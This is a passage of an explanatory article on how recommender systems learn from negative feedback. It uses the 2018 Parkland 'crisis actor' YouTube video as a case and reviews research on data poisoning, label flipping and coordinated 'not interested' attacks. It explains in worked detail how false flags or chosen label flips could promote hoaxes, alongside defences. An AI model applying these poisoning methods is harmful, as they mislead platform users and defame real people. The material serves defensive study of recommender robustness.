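The sigmoid model calculates each video's probability separately. Many recommenders instead assign probabilities that sum to 1 across all videos, so a flag on one video affects all the others. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023), by a team almost entirely at Google, explains how such a model can learn from negative feedback. The paper's model handles retrieval, the stage that picks hundreds of items from a huge collection before a second stage ranks them. It computes a score for each item from the user's recent history, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of the results. This calculation, called the softmax function, gives each item i a probability pᵢ.

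For an item with positive feedback, the loss is −log pᵢ. For an item with negative feedback, the team added what they call a "not-to-recommend" loss:

L = −log(1 − pᵢ)

The system multiplies each term by a weight that the engineers set, then adds the results. In the paper, the negative labels are dislikes and skips, but the formula would treat a flag the same way.

To find the gradient, note that the slope of this loss in pᵢ is 1 / (1 − pᵢ). If item i's own score rises, pᵢ rises at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the score of another item j rises, pᵢ falls at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying gives:

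- slope in the flagged item's score: pᵢ
- slope in the score of each other item j: −pᵢpⱼ / (1 − pᵢ)

The slopes add up to zero, so the flagged item's score falls and the other scores rise by the same total amount. Each of the other scores rises in proportion to its item's current probability.

In an invented example, a search returns four results: a first hoax at 0.4, a second hoax at 0.3, a news report at 0.2 and an unrelated clip at 0.1. When a user flags the first hoax, its slope is 0.4. The slope is −0.4 × 0.3 / 0.6 = −0.2 for the second hoax, −0.133 for the news report and −0.067 for the unrelated clip. The flag lifts the second hoax 50% more than the news report, only because the second hoax was already more prominent.

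The table shows what happens to the probabilities with a step size of 1, which is large but makes the changes easy to see.

| Result | Start | After a flag on the first hoax | After a further flag on the second hoax | After only an approval of the news report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hoax | 0.400 | 0.276 | 0.335 | 0.261 |
| Second hoax | 0.300 | 0.378 | 0.265 | 0.217 |
| News report | 0.200 | 0.236 | 0.279 | 0.434 |
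| Unrelated clip | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.088 |

Flagging the first hoax puts the second on top, and then flagging the second puts the first back on top. A single approval of the news report, without any flags, lowers both hoaxes and moves the report to first place. In a system like this, honest users do more good by approving an accurate video, if one exists, than by flagging false ones one at a time. Attackers can use the same effect, since a false flag on the news report would raise the first hoax by 0.1 and the second by 0.075.

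These figures treat every score as a separate number. In the real model, similar videos have similar embeddings, so a flag on one hoax can also lower another hoax's score, and that drop may outweigh the lift.

The softmax also changes the amplitude argument. A flag moves an item down by pᵢ and an approval moves it up by 1 − pᵢ, just as in the sigmoid model, but among a million videos no item is likely to have a probability near 0.5. A hoax with a probability of 0.002 is already 2,000 times as likely as the average video and could be the top result. One approval moves it 499 times as far as one flag. Twenty approvals move it up by 19.96 and 10,000 flags move it down by 20, so the 20 accounts nearly cancel the flags without any extra influence.

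That calculation gives flags and approvals equal weights and leaves out approvals of rival videos, each of which also pushes the hoax down slightly. Training on a sample of the videos, as Google does, changes the probabilities too. Wang and colleagues say engineers can tune each signal's weight to its strength, its frequency and the size of its loss. In a large collection, that tuning largely determines whether negative feedback has any effect.

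The push does not get stronger when pᵢ is small, which avoids very large gradients. With −log(1 − pᵢ), as pᵢ approaches 0, the slope in pᵢ approaches 1 and the slope in the item's score approaches 0. A simpler way to learn from dislikes would be to give the positive loss a negative weight, but the slope in pᵢ would then be 1 / pᵢ, which grows without limit as pᵢ approaches 0. According to the paper, this makes gradients blow up.

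### What Google measured

Wang and colleagues tested the loss on a short-content platform that serves billions of users. The baseline retrieval model ignored dislikes. Using dislikes both as training labels and as part of each user's input history reduced the homepage dislike rate by 2.44 per cent. Most of this reduction came from the labels, since using dislikes only in the input history reduced the rate by 0.34 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and deleting disliked items from the history reduced it by 0.84 per cent.

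Repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60 per cent on the homepage. The number of users who dismissed a recommendation fell by 2.05 per cent, although the model hadn't trained on dismissals. The number of viewers fell by only 0.14 per cent. In the full-screen feed, the dislike rate fell by 1.10 per cent and repeated dislikes of a creator by 7.10 per cent. Consumption that another model rated as satisfying didn't change, and consumption it rated as unsatisfying fell by 0.35 per cent.

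A separate trial used skips as negative labels in the full-screen feed. Overall enjoyment rose by 0.40 per cent, and the number of daily users who spent at least an hour on the platform rose by 0.61 per cent. Repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44 per cent, and diversity rose by 0.88 per cent. The Kuaishou studies found that skips are poor evidence about any one video, but in bulk they evidently carried some useful information in this trial.

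Live results can't show how strongly the model reacts to one dislike, because users who dislike a video also behave differently in other ways. The team therefore ran 2,000 simulations. In each, an artificial user consumed 49 recommended items along a random path and then watched a fiftieth for a long time. The simulation then split into two branches, and the user disliked the fiftieth item in only one of them. For each branch, the team measured what share of the next recommendations came from the same group of similar content as that item, or from the same creator.

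| How the retrieval model uses dislikes | Change in similar content after a dislike | Change in content from the same creator |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | None |
| In the input history only | −22.7% | −22.8% |
| In the input history and as training labels | −60.8% | −64.1% |

The large drop in similar content suggests that, in this model, shared embeddings lower a second hoax's probability more than the softmax raises it, at least when the system groups the two hoaxes together. A hoax in a different group could still become more likely to be recommended.

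The 60.8 per cent and 2.44 per cent figures measure different things. The simulation tests the retrieval model just after a dislike, while the live trial tests the whole system. In that system, the ranking stage and other rules already responded to dislikes, and most viewing involves no dislike.

Each simulated user's dislike changed only that user's own next recommendations, but the model had learned how to respond from the dislikes of everyone in its training data. The experiments show that dislikes used as labels can have a strong effect. They didn't include a group that disliked accurate videos on purpose, so they don't show how many false dislikes it would take to change what other people see.

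## Trace a wrong label into search results

Google's trials measured dislikes from ordinary users, most of them presumably sincere. The Parkland video is a public case in which a wrong label reached a large audience. Reporters recorded enough at the time to reconstruct most of what happened.

### From a local news clip to first place

In August 2017, the Los Angeles television station KCBS interviewed David Hogg about a confrontation he had witnessed between a lifeguard and a bodysurfer (CNN, 2018). On 20 February 2018, six days after the school shooting, a YouTube user called "mike m." re-uploaded the clip with the description "DAVID HOGG THE ACTOR…." The account had fewer than 1,000 followers, according to Quartz's *How a conspiracy video on YouTube went viral on its own*, citing a New York Times investigation.

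By Wednesday morning the clip was second in YouTube's Trending list, and it moved up to first soon after Vice published *The #1 Trending Video on YouTube Right Now Suggests That a Student*. Vice counted 174,000 views. A HuffPost reporter pointed the video out publicly at 9:43 a.m. Eastern time, and YouTube said at about noon that it had removed the video, according to BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Blamed Its "System" For Letting A Conspiracy Video About A Florida*. By then the video had more than 200,000 views. Most of them probably came before it had spent long in first place, though some may have come from its lower positions in the list.

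Litman-Navarro's *YouTube Says David Hogg "Crisis Actor" Video Should Never Have Been Trending* explains that the video's description broke the rules because it defamed Hogg. The footage itself broke no rule, and the original news clip rightly stayed on YouTube. But other accounts had posted the same footage with the same insinuation, and at least two of those copies were still up when Litman-Navarro wrote.

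### What "misclassified" explains

A person mislabelled the video in its description, and YouTube's software then mislabelled it again. YouTube blamed the software's error on the video's footage from an authoritative news source. The company didn't say which labels the software could assign or how it had learned them. Fortune's *YouTube's New Moderators Mistakenly Pull Right-Wing Channels* (2018), a Bloomberg story, calls the software a screening system, which suggests a filter that failed to keep the video off the list. A model that actively favours news footage would also fit YouTube's statement.

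No public evidence shows that poisoned feedback caused the mistake, and views alone could explain the video's rise. The Trending algorithm used a video's view count, how fast the count was growing and the video's age. Links on 4chan, Twitter and Facebook sent people to the clip, so it could climb the list within a day unless the filter stopped it.

Some of those links came from people who wanted the hoax to spread. The Washington Post, in an article that the NZ Herald republished, reviewed thousands of forum posts and found that 47 minutes after news of the shooting broke, users of the message board 8chan were planning to look for "crisis actors". Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, told the Post that he uses the term "4chan attacks" for campaigns across several sites to make a video trend. Holan and Sherman reported that analysts also saw Russian-linked Twitter accounts promoting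 attacks on the students. Researchers told the Post that it was hard to know whether any single board had been decisive, and one 8chan user marvelled at how much people had produced, saying they had no central plan.

A campaign to send viewers to a video, even a well-organised one, raises its popularity count directly. It becomes data poisoning only if a model then trains on those views and learns something false. There is also no public evidence of the hyperactive YouTube accounts that El Mhamdi imagined. The uploader was obscure, and any amplification the reporters found was mostly on other sites. To test El Mhamdi's explanation, YouTube's engineers would have to retrain the classifier without the suspect accounts' feedback and check whether the wrong label disappeared. YouTube has not published such a test.

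### Trending, search and recommendations

El Mhamdi's example is about search, but the video that became famous was at the top of Trending, which ranks videos without a query. Reporters also found hoaxes in search results and recommendations that week, but those were mostly different videos.

| Part of YouTube | What determines the order | What reporters found in February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Trending | View count, growth in views and age of the video, with different lists for different places | The relabelled Hogg clip in first place |
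| Search | Relevance to the query, engagement and quality | Other conspiracy videos near the top for "David Hogg" |
| Recommendations | Mainly the viewer's own history on the homepage, and the current video when suggesting the next one | More hoaxes for people who watched the Hogg clip |

The entries for search and recommendations come from YouTube's current help page, so the 2018 systems may have worked differently.

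Katzowitz reports in *YouTube still has a conspiracy video problem* that the first three search results for "David Hogg" came from conspiracy channels on 21 February, the day the clip topped Trending. NDTV's *For A Moment, YouTube's Top-Trending Video Was Promoting A Florida Shooting Conspiracy* (2018), a Washington Post story, lists hoaxes that were still among the top results after the clip was removed, including one that promised Hogg's "Dirty Secret". The evidence closest to El Mhamdi's query is in Gizmodo's *YouTube Promoted a Conspiracy Theory Following a Mass Shooting, Again*, which reports that searches for Parkland-related videos also brought up claims of a "false flag", meaning a staged attack.

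By the time Quartz looked, the results were mostly videos from MSNBC, CNN, NBC News and others debunking the theory. YouTube said it had begun favouring authoritative sources in 2017, but that in some circumstances the changes weren't working quickly enough. None of these reporters logged the rankings systematically or said where the removed clip had appeared in search. Their reports show that people who searched for a survivor's name could get hoaxes first, but not how many people did or for how long.

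The recommendations had a similar problem. Vice warned that anyone who watched the clip was likely to be offered others that claimed to show Hogg "forgetting his lines" on CNN. Jonathan Albright, a professor and data journalist, used YouTube's interface for programmers to search for "crisis actors" and collected the "next up" recommendations for each result. That gave him about 9,000 videos with almost four billion views in total. BuzzFeed News examined his data for *A Researcher Just Found A 9,000-Video Network Of YouTube Conspiracy-Related Videos* and found that the list began with Parkland and soon branched into the Kennedy assassination, chemtrails and vaccines.

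The four billion figure overstates the reach of the hoaxes, because the list also includes mainstream news and late-night comedy. The more useful number is about 50 million, the combined views of the 50 most-watched conspiracy videos about mass shootings. Albright also started from the conspiracy theorists' own term, so his list shows where YouTube led people who were already watching such videos and is weak evidence of what someone interested in the news would have seen.

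YouTube has replaced its Trending page with charts for categories such as music and podcasts, and with personalised recommendations (Li, *YouTube removing the Trending page in favor of Charts, recommendations*). Android Authority gave the removal date as 21 July 2025. An auditor today therefore has to look at search and recommendations, where a mistake is harder to notice. In 2018 a reporter could open one public list and see what many other people saw. If a recommender now shows a hoax to a hundred thousand people on their own homepages, there is no such list to check.

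### How feedback on one video moves another

Removing the clip affected one upload. If the platform instead trains a model on flags against the clip, the scores of other videos also change. In a simple model, the size of that change is easy to calculate.

Suppose a linear model represents each video as a list of numbers x, called features, which might record the words in the title, the people on screen and the source of the footage. The model has a list of weights w, one for each feature. To score video B, it multiplies each weight by the matching feature and adds up the results, which gives the dot product w · x_B.

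A user now gives feedback on video A. The slope of the loss with respect to A's score is p − y, as before, so the slope with respect to each weight is p − y times A's matching feature. Training subtracts that slope, multiplied by the learning rate (the step size in the earlier examples), from each weight. The new weights are

w − (learning rate) × (slope at A) × x_A

Taking the dot product of the new weights with x_B and subtracting B's old score leaves

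change in B's score = −(learning rate) × (slope at A) × (x_A · x_B)

The last factor is the model's measure of how similar the two videos are. If it is zero, feedback on A does not change B's score. If it is negative, a flag on A raises B's score.

In this invented example, every feature list has length 1, so a video's similarity to itself is 1, and every video starts at p = 0.5. Two users flag the hoax at the same moment. Each flag has a slope of 0.5, the platform adds the two slopes to get 1, and the learning rate is 1.

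| Video | Similarity to the hoax | Change in score | New p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hoax | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.269 |
| A re-upload of the hoax | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.289 |
| The original news report | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.332 |
| An unrelated video | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.475 |

The platform wants the re-upload's score to fall, and the model demoted that copy even though nobody had flagged it. But the genuine report's score also falls, from 0.5 to 0.332, although nobody objected to the report. A debunking video's score would probably fall too, because the video would tend to show the same footage, name the same teenager and have the word "actor" in its title.

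After the two flags, the report's score is only 0.3 above the hoax's, a gap equal to 1 minus the similarity between the two videos. If the model's features covered only the pictures and sound, the similarity would be 1, and the report and its copy would always have the same score, whatever feedback users gave. The features have to include the description because that is where the falsehood was.

Approval also spreads between the videos. If two users approve the original report and nobody flags anything, the report rises to 0.731 and the hoax rises with it to 0.668. A model could therefore learn from honest viewers to rate a hoax as trustworthy, because the hoax contains footage they trust. This is one possible explanation for YouTube's misclassification, though YouTube has never confirmed it. If two users approve the report while two others flag the hoax, the report ends at 0.574 and the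 hoax at 0.426. The gap between their scores is then 0.6, twice what either pair of users produces alone.

The same formula holds for small steps in a neural network, which is nonlinear, if x is the list of slopes of a video's score with respect to the network's parameters. Engineers can compute those slopes for any two videos. The similarity changes as the network trains, so a value measured in January may be wrong by June. Google's simulated dislikes suggest that the effect can be large in practice.

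Many recommenders also learn parameters tied to a single upload's ID, and changes to these parameters don't carry over to other videos. A re-upload gets a new ID, so if the model has stored its correction in those parameters, the correction won't apply to the next copy of the hoax. An engineer checking whether a correction worked should therefore look up the scores of the flagged video, a fresh copy and the genuine report.

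### Rank brings views, and views bring training data

A high position in search brings a video more views, which give the model more evidence about it. YouTube says it may use how long people watched a video after a query to judge whether other users consider it relevant to that query. Even without an attacker, this exposure loop can keep a hoax near the top if it starts there, because it collects watch time while a better video further down collects very little.

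Pólya's urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how much early views matter. In this example, viewers like two videos equally, and each new viewer picks one with a probability equal to its share of the views so far. If each video starts with one view, every final split is equally likely, so one may end with 90 per cent of the audience by luck. If each starts with 100 views, the final split will lie between 43 and 57 per cent about 19 times out of 20.

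In this model, a video's expected final share equals its starting share. Suppose a hoax and a news report have one view each, and 20 accounts then watch the hoax. The hoax now has 21 of the 22 views, so its expected final share is 95 per cent. If each video had begun with 1,000 views, the same 20 accounts would have raised the hoax's expected share to only 50.5 per cent. The first hours after a shooting are therefore dangerous, because there are few videos about it and hardly any data on each.

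Real search pages can be worse than the urn, since the first result may attract more than its share of clicks. But a platform can do better than the urn by comparing watch time per showing at the same position, instead of total watch time, so that a video gets no credit just for having been on top. YouTube doesn't say on its page whether it makes this correction. It says that quality signals also count in search, and that it works to put trusted sources first for news, which could break the loop if the system recognises a news event in time.

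Negative feedback is slow to interrupt the loop. At the planning rate, an average of 1,000 people will watch a video before one rejects it. A lie about a teenager who has just survived a massacre may well draw rejections sooner, but a hoax can gain a lead in its first few hundred views.

Search suggestions can also feed the loop. Quartz found that when people typed "David Hogg" into YouTube's search box, it suggested "David Hogg actor" and "David Hogg crisis actor". Popular searches drove those suggestions, so each person who followed one helped keep it there. Press coverage can feed the loop too, because someone who reads that a hoax is trending may look it up and add to its watch time. Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor who studies misinformation, told Holan and Sherman that few people knew the term "crisis actor" before Parkland and that everyone did afterwards, probably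 in part because of media coverage.

### Accurate labels can be lost in the clean-up

YouTube also made the opposite mistake after Parkland, when some of its moderators wrongly removed videos and whole channels, many of them right-wing or about guns. In December 2017, the company had said it would assign more than 10,000 people to moderating content. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that newer staff "may misapply some of our policies" and promised to reinstate anything removed in error. YouTube didn't say which removals were errors, so the best evidence that a removal was a mistake is that the video or channel was later reinstated.

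On 20 February, the same day "mike m." uploaded the Hogg clip, moderators removed three videos from the Military Arms Channel, which had nearly 700,000 subscribers. Two of them, one about opening a gun shop and one about a new rifle, reappeared on 28 February, according to The Outline's *YouTube is taking down conspiracy theorist channels and popular gun videos*. By then the owner had suspended his own channel to avoid further penalties, so even a temporary mistake affected more than the three videos.

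Airgun channels fared worse. The Outline's *YouTube has lost control of its moderators* reports that YouTube shut down a string of them, mostly without warning, while leaving many similar ones alone. YouTube reinstated at least eight, including HoldOverVlog, which appealed on 27 February, was refused, and was back ten hours later. Verdict reported a less clear-cut case involving Bombard's Body Language, a channel with 264,000 subscribers that analysed the behaviour of the Parkland survivors. YouTube banned it permanently despite its clean record, then lifted the ban but stopped many of its videos from earning money. The ban may have been a mistake, or YouTube may have settled on a milder penalty.

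None of these reports covers how the videos came to the moderators' attention. YouTube said at the time that it reviewed any video users flagged under its harassment policy, so organised flagging is possible, but it's only a guess. New staff working through a backlog under public pressure could have made the same mistakes without it.

Suppose a platform trains a model on its moderators' decisions. A moderator wrongly removes an airgun review that the model scores at p = 0.5, and the platform records the label 0. With a learning rate of 1, the score of a second airgun review with a similarity of 0.9 falls to 0.389, even though no moderator has looked at it. Putting the first review back online doesn't change the model's weights, so the platform also has to correct the label and train again. New feedback may take a long time to repair the damage because of the exposure loop, in which the second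 review's lower rank brings it fewer viewers and therefore fewer approvals.

### Later shootings

False labels still spread quickly after real or rumoured shootings. In April 2026, gunfire outside the White House Correspondents' Dinner forced the evacuation of President Trump. Posts claiming that the White House had staged the attack drew 80 million views on X within two days, according to a NewsGuard count reported in *Trump shooting scare renews 'staged' conspiracy theory*, an AFP story in The Standard. AFP found no evidence for the claim. The count covers many posts, whereas the Hogg figure was for one video. AFP doesn't say how many of the views came from X's recommendations, so the count alone can't show that a ranking model made a mistake.

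Many of the accounts had said the same about the attempts on Trump's life in 2024. A recommender that had learned from the popularity of those earlier posts could score similar new posts highly before anyone had reacted to them, in the same way that approval of a news report can raise a hoax's score.

Bluewin's *How conspiracy theories explode after the attack on Trump* describes short Instagram videos, some with an AI-generated voice, that repeat the suspect's name and hint at a hidden story. Their supposed evidence included a post on X that was more than three years old and contained only the name. Roland Imhoff, a psychologist at the University of Mainz, warned that people often remember the first account they hear better than later ones and use it to interpret later news. If so, a hoax that tops the search results for one morning does more harm than its share of the views would suggest.

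The closest recent parallel to the Hogg clip is a video that went viral on 18 September 2026 with a caption about a gunman in Manhattan. Police had confirmed no such shooting. According to Banerjee (2026), in *Was there an active shooter in NYC today*, the footage seemed to come either from a July 2025 shooting that killed four people there or from routine security for the UN General Assembly. The story was still developing, so the footage's origin is uncertain. Either way, the pictures may well have been genuine, as they were in 2018, and a classifier that examined only the pictures would have found nothing wrong.

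## Estimate what a coordinated group can do

Reporting on Parkland shows that people organised to spread the hoax, but reporters had no way to measure the effect on YouTube's models. Researchers have measured the damage from attacks on their own models. It ranges from almost none to accuracy no better than guessing, depending in large part on what the simulated attackers control.

| What the group controls | Who has roughly this power on a video platform |
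|---|---|
| The gradients themselves | People whose devices do part of the training, or an intruder |
| Whole training examples | People who upload videos and also react to them, though only in part |
| Only the labels on existing examples | People who flag or approve other people's videos |
| Only "not interested" clicks | Any viewer |

### From gradients to data

When a system averages gradients, a participant who can send any gradient can set the average to any value. Suppose 99 honest participants send gradients that add up to 50, and one attacker wants the average of all 100 to be −1. The attacker sends −150, because (50 − 150) / 100 = −1.

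In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) measured the damage attackers could do to image classifiers that sort small colour photographs into ten classes. When attackers supplied 1 per cent of the gradients at each training step and the system averaged all the gradients, accuracy never rose above about 10 per cent, the same as guessing.

A viewer can't send a slope of −150, because the slope of one unweighted event stays between −1 and 1. How much of the attacker's power remains when they can supply only data?

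Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions all of it does. In their setting, every user has a personal model, and the system also learns one shared model. It chooses all of these models together to minimise

Loss = Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

Here θₙ is user n's personal model, Dₙ is that user's data and ρ is the shared model. Lₙ measures how badly the personal model fits the user's data. R penalizes the distance between the personal model and the shared one. A common choice is c × ‖ρ − θₙ‖², the squared distance multiplied by a constant c.

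The theorem concerns one dishonest user who wants to move the shared model to a chosen target. If the user could do this by sending made-up gradients that converge over time, they can also bring the model as close to the target as they like by supplying only data, and the reverse is also true.

In the proof, the attacker manipulates the shared model through their own personal model. A user of this system affects the shared model only through the penalty, so the attacker first works out which personal model would pull the shared one to the target. The attacker then provides plenty of data, labelled as that personal model would label it. Because the system learns the preferences of anyone who provides enough data, it learns these false preferences too, which pulls the shared model to the target.

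Three assumptions matter here. Each Lₙ must be convex, meaning its graph is bowl-shaped and has no separate low points where training could get stuck. The learning rate must stay constant. The system must also recover an honest user's preferred model to any desired accuracy, with high probability, once that user has supplied enough data, regardless of what others supply. Any designer of a personalised system would want this last property, but the attacker exploits it. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that personalised linear and logistic regression have this property.

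The theory generally doesn't cover deep neural networks, because a user has no single preferred set of parameters to recover. If two neurons swap places, the parameters change but the network computes the same function. The theory does cover the last layer if the engineers keep the other layers fixed.

### The attack on handwritten digits and its remedy

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested their attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, with 9 classified as 0. The gradient version of the attack succeeded against the squared penalty. The data version also relabelled the digits completely, using 2,000 invented examples, about 3 per cent of the number of honest ones (60,000).

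Those 2,000 examples had pixel values outside the range of any real image and weren't pictures of digits. A version with valid pixel values worked equally well but needed far more examples. In linear regression, one example is enough in theory, but its size must grow with the number of users, so a basic check for outliers could catch it. The attacker can instead split it into many examples of ordinary size, but doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the number of examples needed.

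The remedy is to stop squaring the distance in the penalty. To see why this helps, suppose each model is a single number. Ten honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 0, and the attacker's personal model is at a.

With the squared penalty, the shared model minimises 10ρ² + (ρ − a)², which gives ρ = a / 11. An attacker who wants the shared model at 1 sets a to 11, and one who wants it at 100 sets a to 1,100. With the unsquared penalty, the shared model minimises 10|ρ| + |ρ − a|. Each step from 0 towards a now costs ten times as much as it saves, so the shared model stays at 0 however large a is. (In one dimension, this replaces the mean of the users' models with their median.)

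The gradient attack that defeated the squared penalty failed against the unsquared one. The equivalence theorem covers both penalties, so data poisoning is still no weaker than gradient attacks. But the unsquared penalty weakens both kinds of attack, because no user can pull the shared model with a force greater than c. Capping each account's total gradient works in much the same way.

No remedy can remove the group's influence altogether. Farhadkhani and colleagues also derived a minimum error for any algorithm in this setting. If F of the N users are attackers, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model will stay closer to the honest users' average than F / (N − F) times the widest disagreement between any two honest users. With 20 attackers and 1,000 honest users, that is 2 per cent of the widest disagreement. If at least half the users are attackers, no guarantee of this kind is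 possible.

Attackers can therefore have more influence on contested topics. If honest users largely agree about whether a video answers a search, 2 per cent of their disagreement is almost nothing. But they disagree sharply about what counts as hate speech, so attackers can shift the model further there, and a better algorithm can't prevent it.

### Neural networks are harder to poison with data

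The convex theory does not cover the neural networks that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked. Their data attackers first computed a damaging gradient and then searched for images that would produce something close to it. Each image has only 3,072 pixel values, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so many gradients have no matching image.

The result depended heavily on the training rule. With plain gradient descent and averaging, poisoned images making up 1 per cent of each batch caused three of the four runs to diverge. With Adam, a popular rule that rescales gradients, the poisoned images mostly slowed training. The best accuracy was 66.3 per cent, compared with 67.1 per cent without an attack. At 20 per cent poison, it was still between 61 and 63 per cent, depending on the attack, but the networks needed 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach it instead of four.

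Adam gave no such protection against arbitrary gradients, which at 1 per cent reduced the accuracy of Adam-trained networks to chance. So for neural networks, an attacker who controlled only the data could clearly do less damage than one who controlled the gradients. The YouTube ranking model described earlier uses Adagrad, which also rescales gradients and so may give some of the same protection against poisoned data, but the experiments didn't include Adagrad.

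These attackers also knew far more about the model than any viewer does. They saw its parameters before every step and designed new images each time. The attack became weaker when the poisoned images had to stay close to real photographs.

### Wrong labels on real examples

A viewer who falsely flags a survivor's video can at most change the label that the platform records, not the video itself. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies attackers who can only change labels. They can't add examples, alter images or manipulate the gradients directly.

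The attackers' flipping budget has two parts: the share k of labels they control in each training batch, and the share b of those labels they may change. If k = 0.2 and b = 0.25, they control 200 labels in a batch of 1,000 examples and may change 50 of them. The overall share of false labels is k × b, or 5 per cent in this example.

In a logistic model, an example with features x and label y contributes (p − y) × x to the gradient, where p is the model's predicted probability. Changing the label from 0 to 1 subtracts x, and changing it from 1 to 0 adds x. Neither change depends on p, so the effect of a flip depends on how closely x lines up with the direction in which honest data push the model, however sure the model was. When gradients are averaged, the effects of separate flips add up, so the most damaging choice is to flip the labels with the largest individual effects. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi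 proved that this is the best an attacker can do in a single step, though not necessarily over a whole training run.

They tested the method on MNIST and on the same kind of colour photographs that Bouaziz and colleagues used, with logistic regression and a small two-layer network. They report that flipping only 5 per cent of labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable if the labels are well chosen. Flipping the same number at random did less damage. This comparison is useful to a platform because it separates the harm that false labels do in general from the extra harm done by knowing which ones to falsify.

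For the same overall share of false labels, attackers often harmed the model more by controlling many examples and changing a few of them than by controlling few and changing most. The evidence is modest, because the clearest test involved only telling 0s from 1s. But if the result holds for recommenders, accounts that react honestly to hundreds of videos and lie about a handful could be more dangerous than accounts that always lie, and would probably be harder to spot.

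El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi designed the attack against averaging, but it also reduced accuracy when the system combined gradients with a median or trimmed mean, which limit the effect of extreme values. In tests on the two-layer network, it did almost as much damage as a well-known attack that sends arbitrary gradients. False labels produce gradients of ordinary size, which helps explain these results. The attackers' gradients were on average between 0.04 and 2.8 per cent longer than the honest ones, so a platform that looks for unusually long gradients would have missed them.

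The trimmed mean in these tests discarded the highest and lowest 10 per cent of values, while the share of false labels ranged from 5 to 45 per cent. Nobody should expect it to cope with shares at the upper end of that range, so only the results at 5 and 10 per cent count against it.

The whole experiment relies on the strong assumption that the attackers can read the model's parameters and gradients in every round and choose new flips accordingly. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi point out that attackers without this access could train a stand-in model on the data they control. They expect this to work less well but give no results for it.

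The attackers also had a different aim from a group promoting a hoax. They were trying to ruin the model for everyone, which a platform would quickly notice. A group that wants the crisis-actor video to rank first for one search is better off if every other search keeps working.

### "Not interested" clicks on Kuaishou data

De Toni and colleagues gave their simulated group the least power, allowing its members only to click "not interested" on videos the system showed them. The group targeted the proposed design described earlier, in which a classifier scores the videos and a held-out group's rejections set a shared cut-off.

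In the experiment, only the cut-off changed, while the recommender and the classifier stayed the same. The clicks therefore produced no gradients and did not train any model on false information, so this is threshold manipulation rather than gradient poisoning.

The theorem in the 2026 paper says how much the group can move the cut-off. Suppose the held-out group has Q users, of whom K are coordinated, and the coordinated users reject an average share r of what the system recommends to them. The platform has promised that users will reject at most a share α of their recommendations on average. For honest users, the expected share of unwanted videos is then at most

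α − K × r / (Q + 1)

or zero if that number is negative. The group uses up part of the allowance, and the system has to filter everyone's recommendations more strictly to keep its promise.

Suppose there are 3,999 held-out users. Honest users reject 0.2 per cent of what they see, about the rate De Toni and colleagues give for two categories of video in their data. The platform wants to cut this by a quarter, so it sets α at 0.15 per cent. Coordinated users reject 10 per cent of their recommendations.

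| Coordinated users among the 3,999 | Allowance they use up | Most that honest users should still see | Cut in unwanted videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15% | at least 25% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.10% | at least 50% |
| 40 | 0.10% | 0.05% | at least 75% |
| 60 | 0.15% | 0 | 100% |

In the formula, r is the group's rejection rate after filtering. If the stricter cut-off removes the videos the group rejected, r falls and the group loses influence.

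The honest users asked for a cut of a quarter in the videos they would reject. The system cuts more than that, which looks like a gain for them, but to do so it also has to drop videos they would have enjoyed.

#### How much worse the recommendations became

De Toni and colleagues ran the simulation on the KuaiRand records with about 4,000 held-out users, so 1 per cent was about 40 people. They set the system to cut unwanted videos by 25 per cent and measured the quality of honest users' recommendations mainly by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG).

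The nDCG of a list of 20 videos is the number of points it earns divided by the highest total that any ordering could have earned. Each video that the user turns out to want earns 1 / log₂(rank + 1) points, which is 1 point in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.33 in seventh. If a user wants two videos and they appear in first and third place, the score is 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92. If the filter removes the first of them and an unwanted video takes its place, the score drops to 0.31.

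Forty coordinated users, who each rejected at most 1 per cent of what they saw, reduced nDCG by up to 20 per cent. This worst case requires the group to reject the videos that the classifier scores as least likely to be unwanted, and viewers can't see those scores. Rejecting those videos is so effective because the filter removes the riskiest videos first, so the rejected ones keep counting against the system until the cut-off is very strict.

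The paper's charts use a different number, the "reduction", which is easy to misread. De Toni and colleagues define it as the fall in the quality score divided by the group's share of users. For a group making up 1 per cent of users, a reduction of 1 means the score fell by 0.01. Any value above 1 means the damage was out of proportion to the group's size.

A large reduction can therefore be a tiny loss. Four coordinated users, 0.1 per cent of the total, achieved a reduction of up to 5 when they rejected one video in a thousand, which is a fall of up to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages in the text also seem to be absolute falls on that scale, because they roughly match the reduction multiplied by the group's share of users. If so, the "20 per cent" is a fall of 0.2, and the loss relative to the starting score would be larger than 20 per cent.

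Groups that used only what a viewer can see did much less damage. They caused hardly any loss when they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of their recommendations. When about eight members each rejected 10 per cent, a group that targeted the most-liked videos lowered nDCG by about 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a group that knew the classifier's scores. Recall, the share of wanted videos that make it into the top 20, fell by 10 per cent with the first group and 60 per cent with the second.

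Much of the loss came from the system replacing each video it removed with one that the user had already watched and hadn't reject​ed. When 40 group members knew the scores and rejected 10 per cent of their recommendations, up to 80 per cent of what honest users saw was repeats. A platform that used new videos from trusted channels as replacements might do better, though De Toni and colleagues didn't test that.

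The repeats could also make matters worse over time, because people click "not interested" on videos they are tired of seeing. In this design, those clicks would tighten the cut-off again and bring more repeats. De Toni and colleagues point out that a few sincere users who reject a lot of videos could start this process without any attacker.

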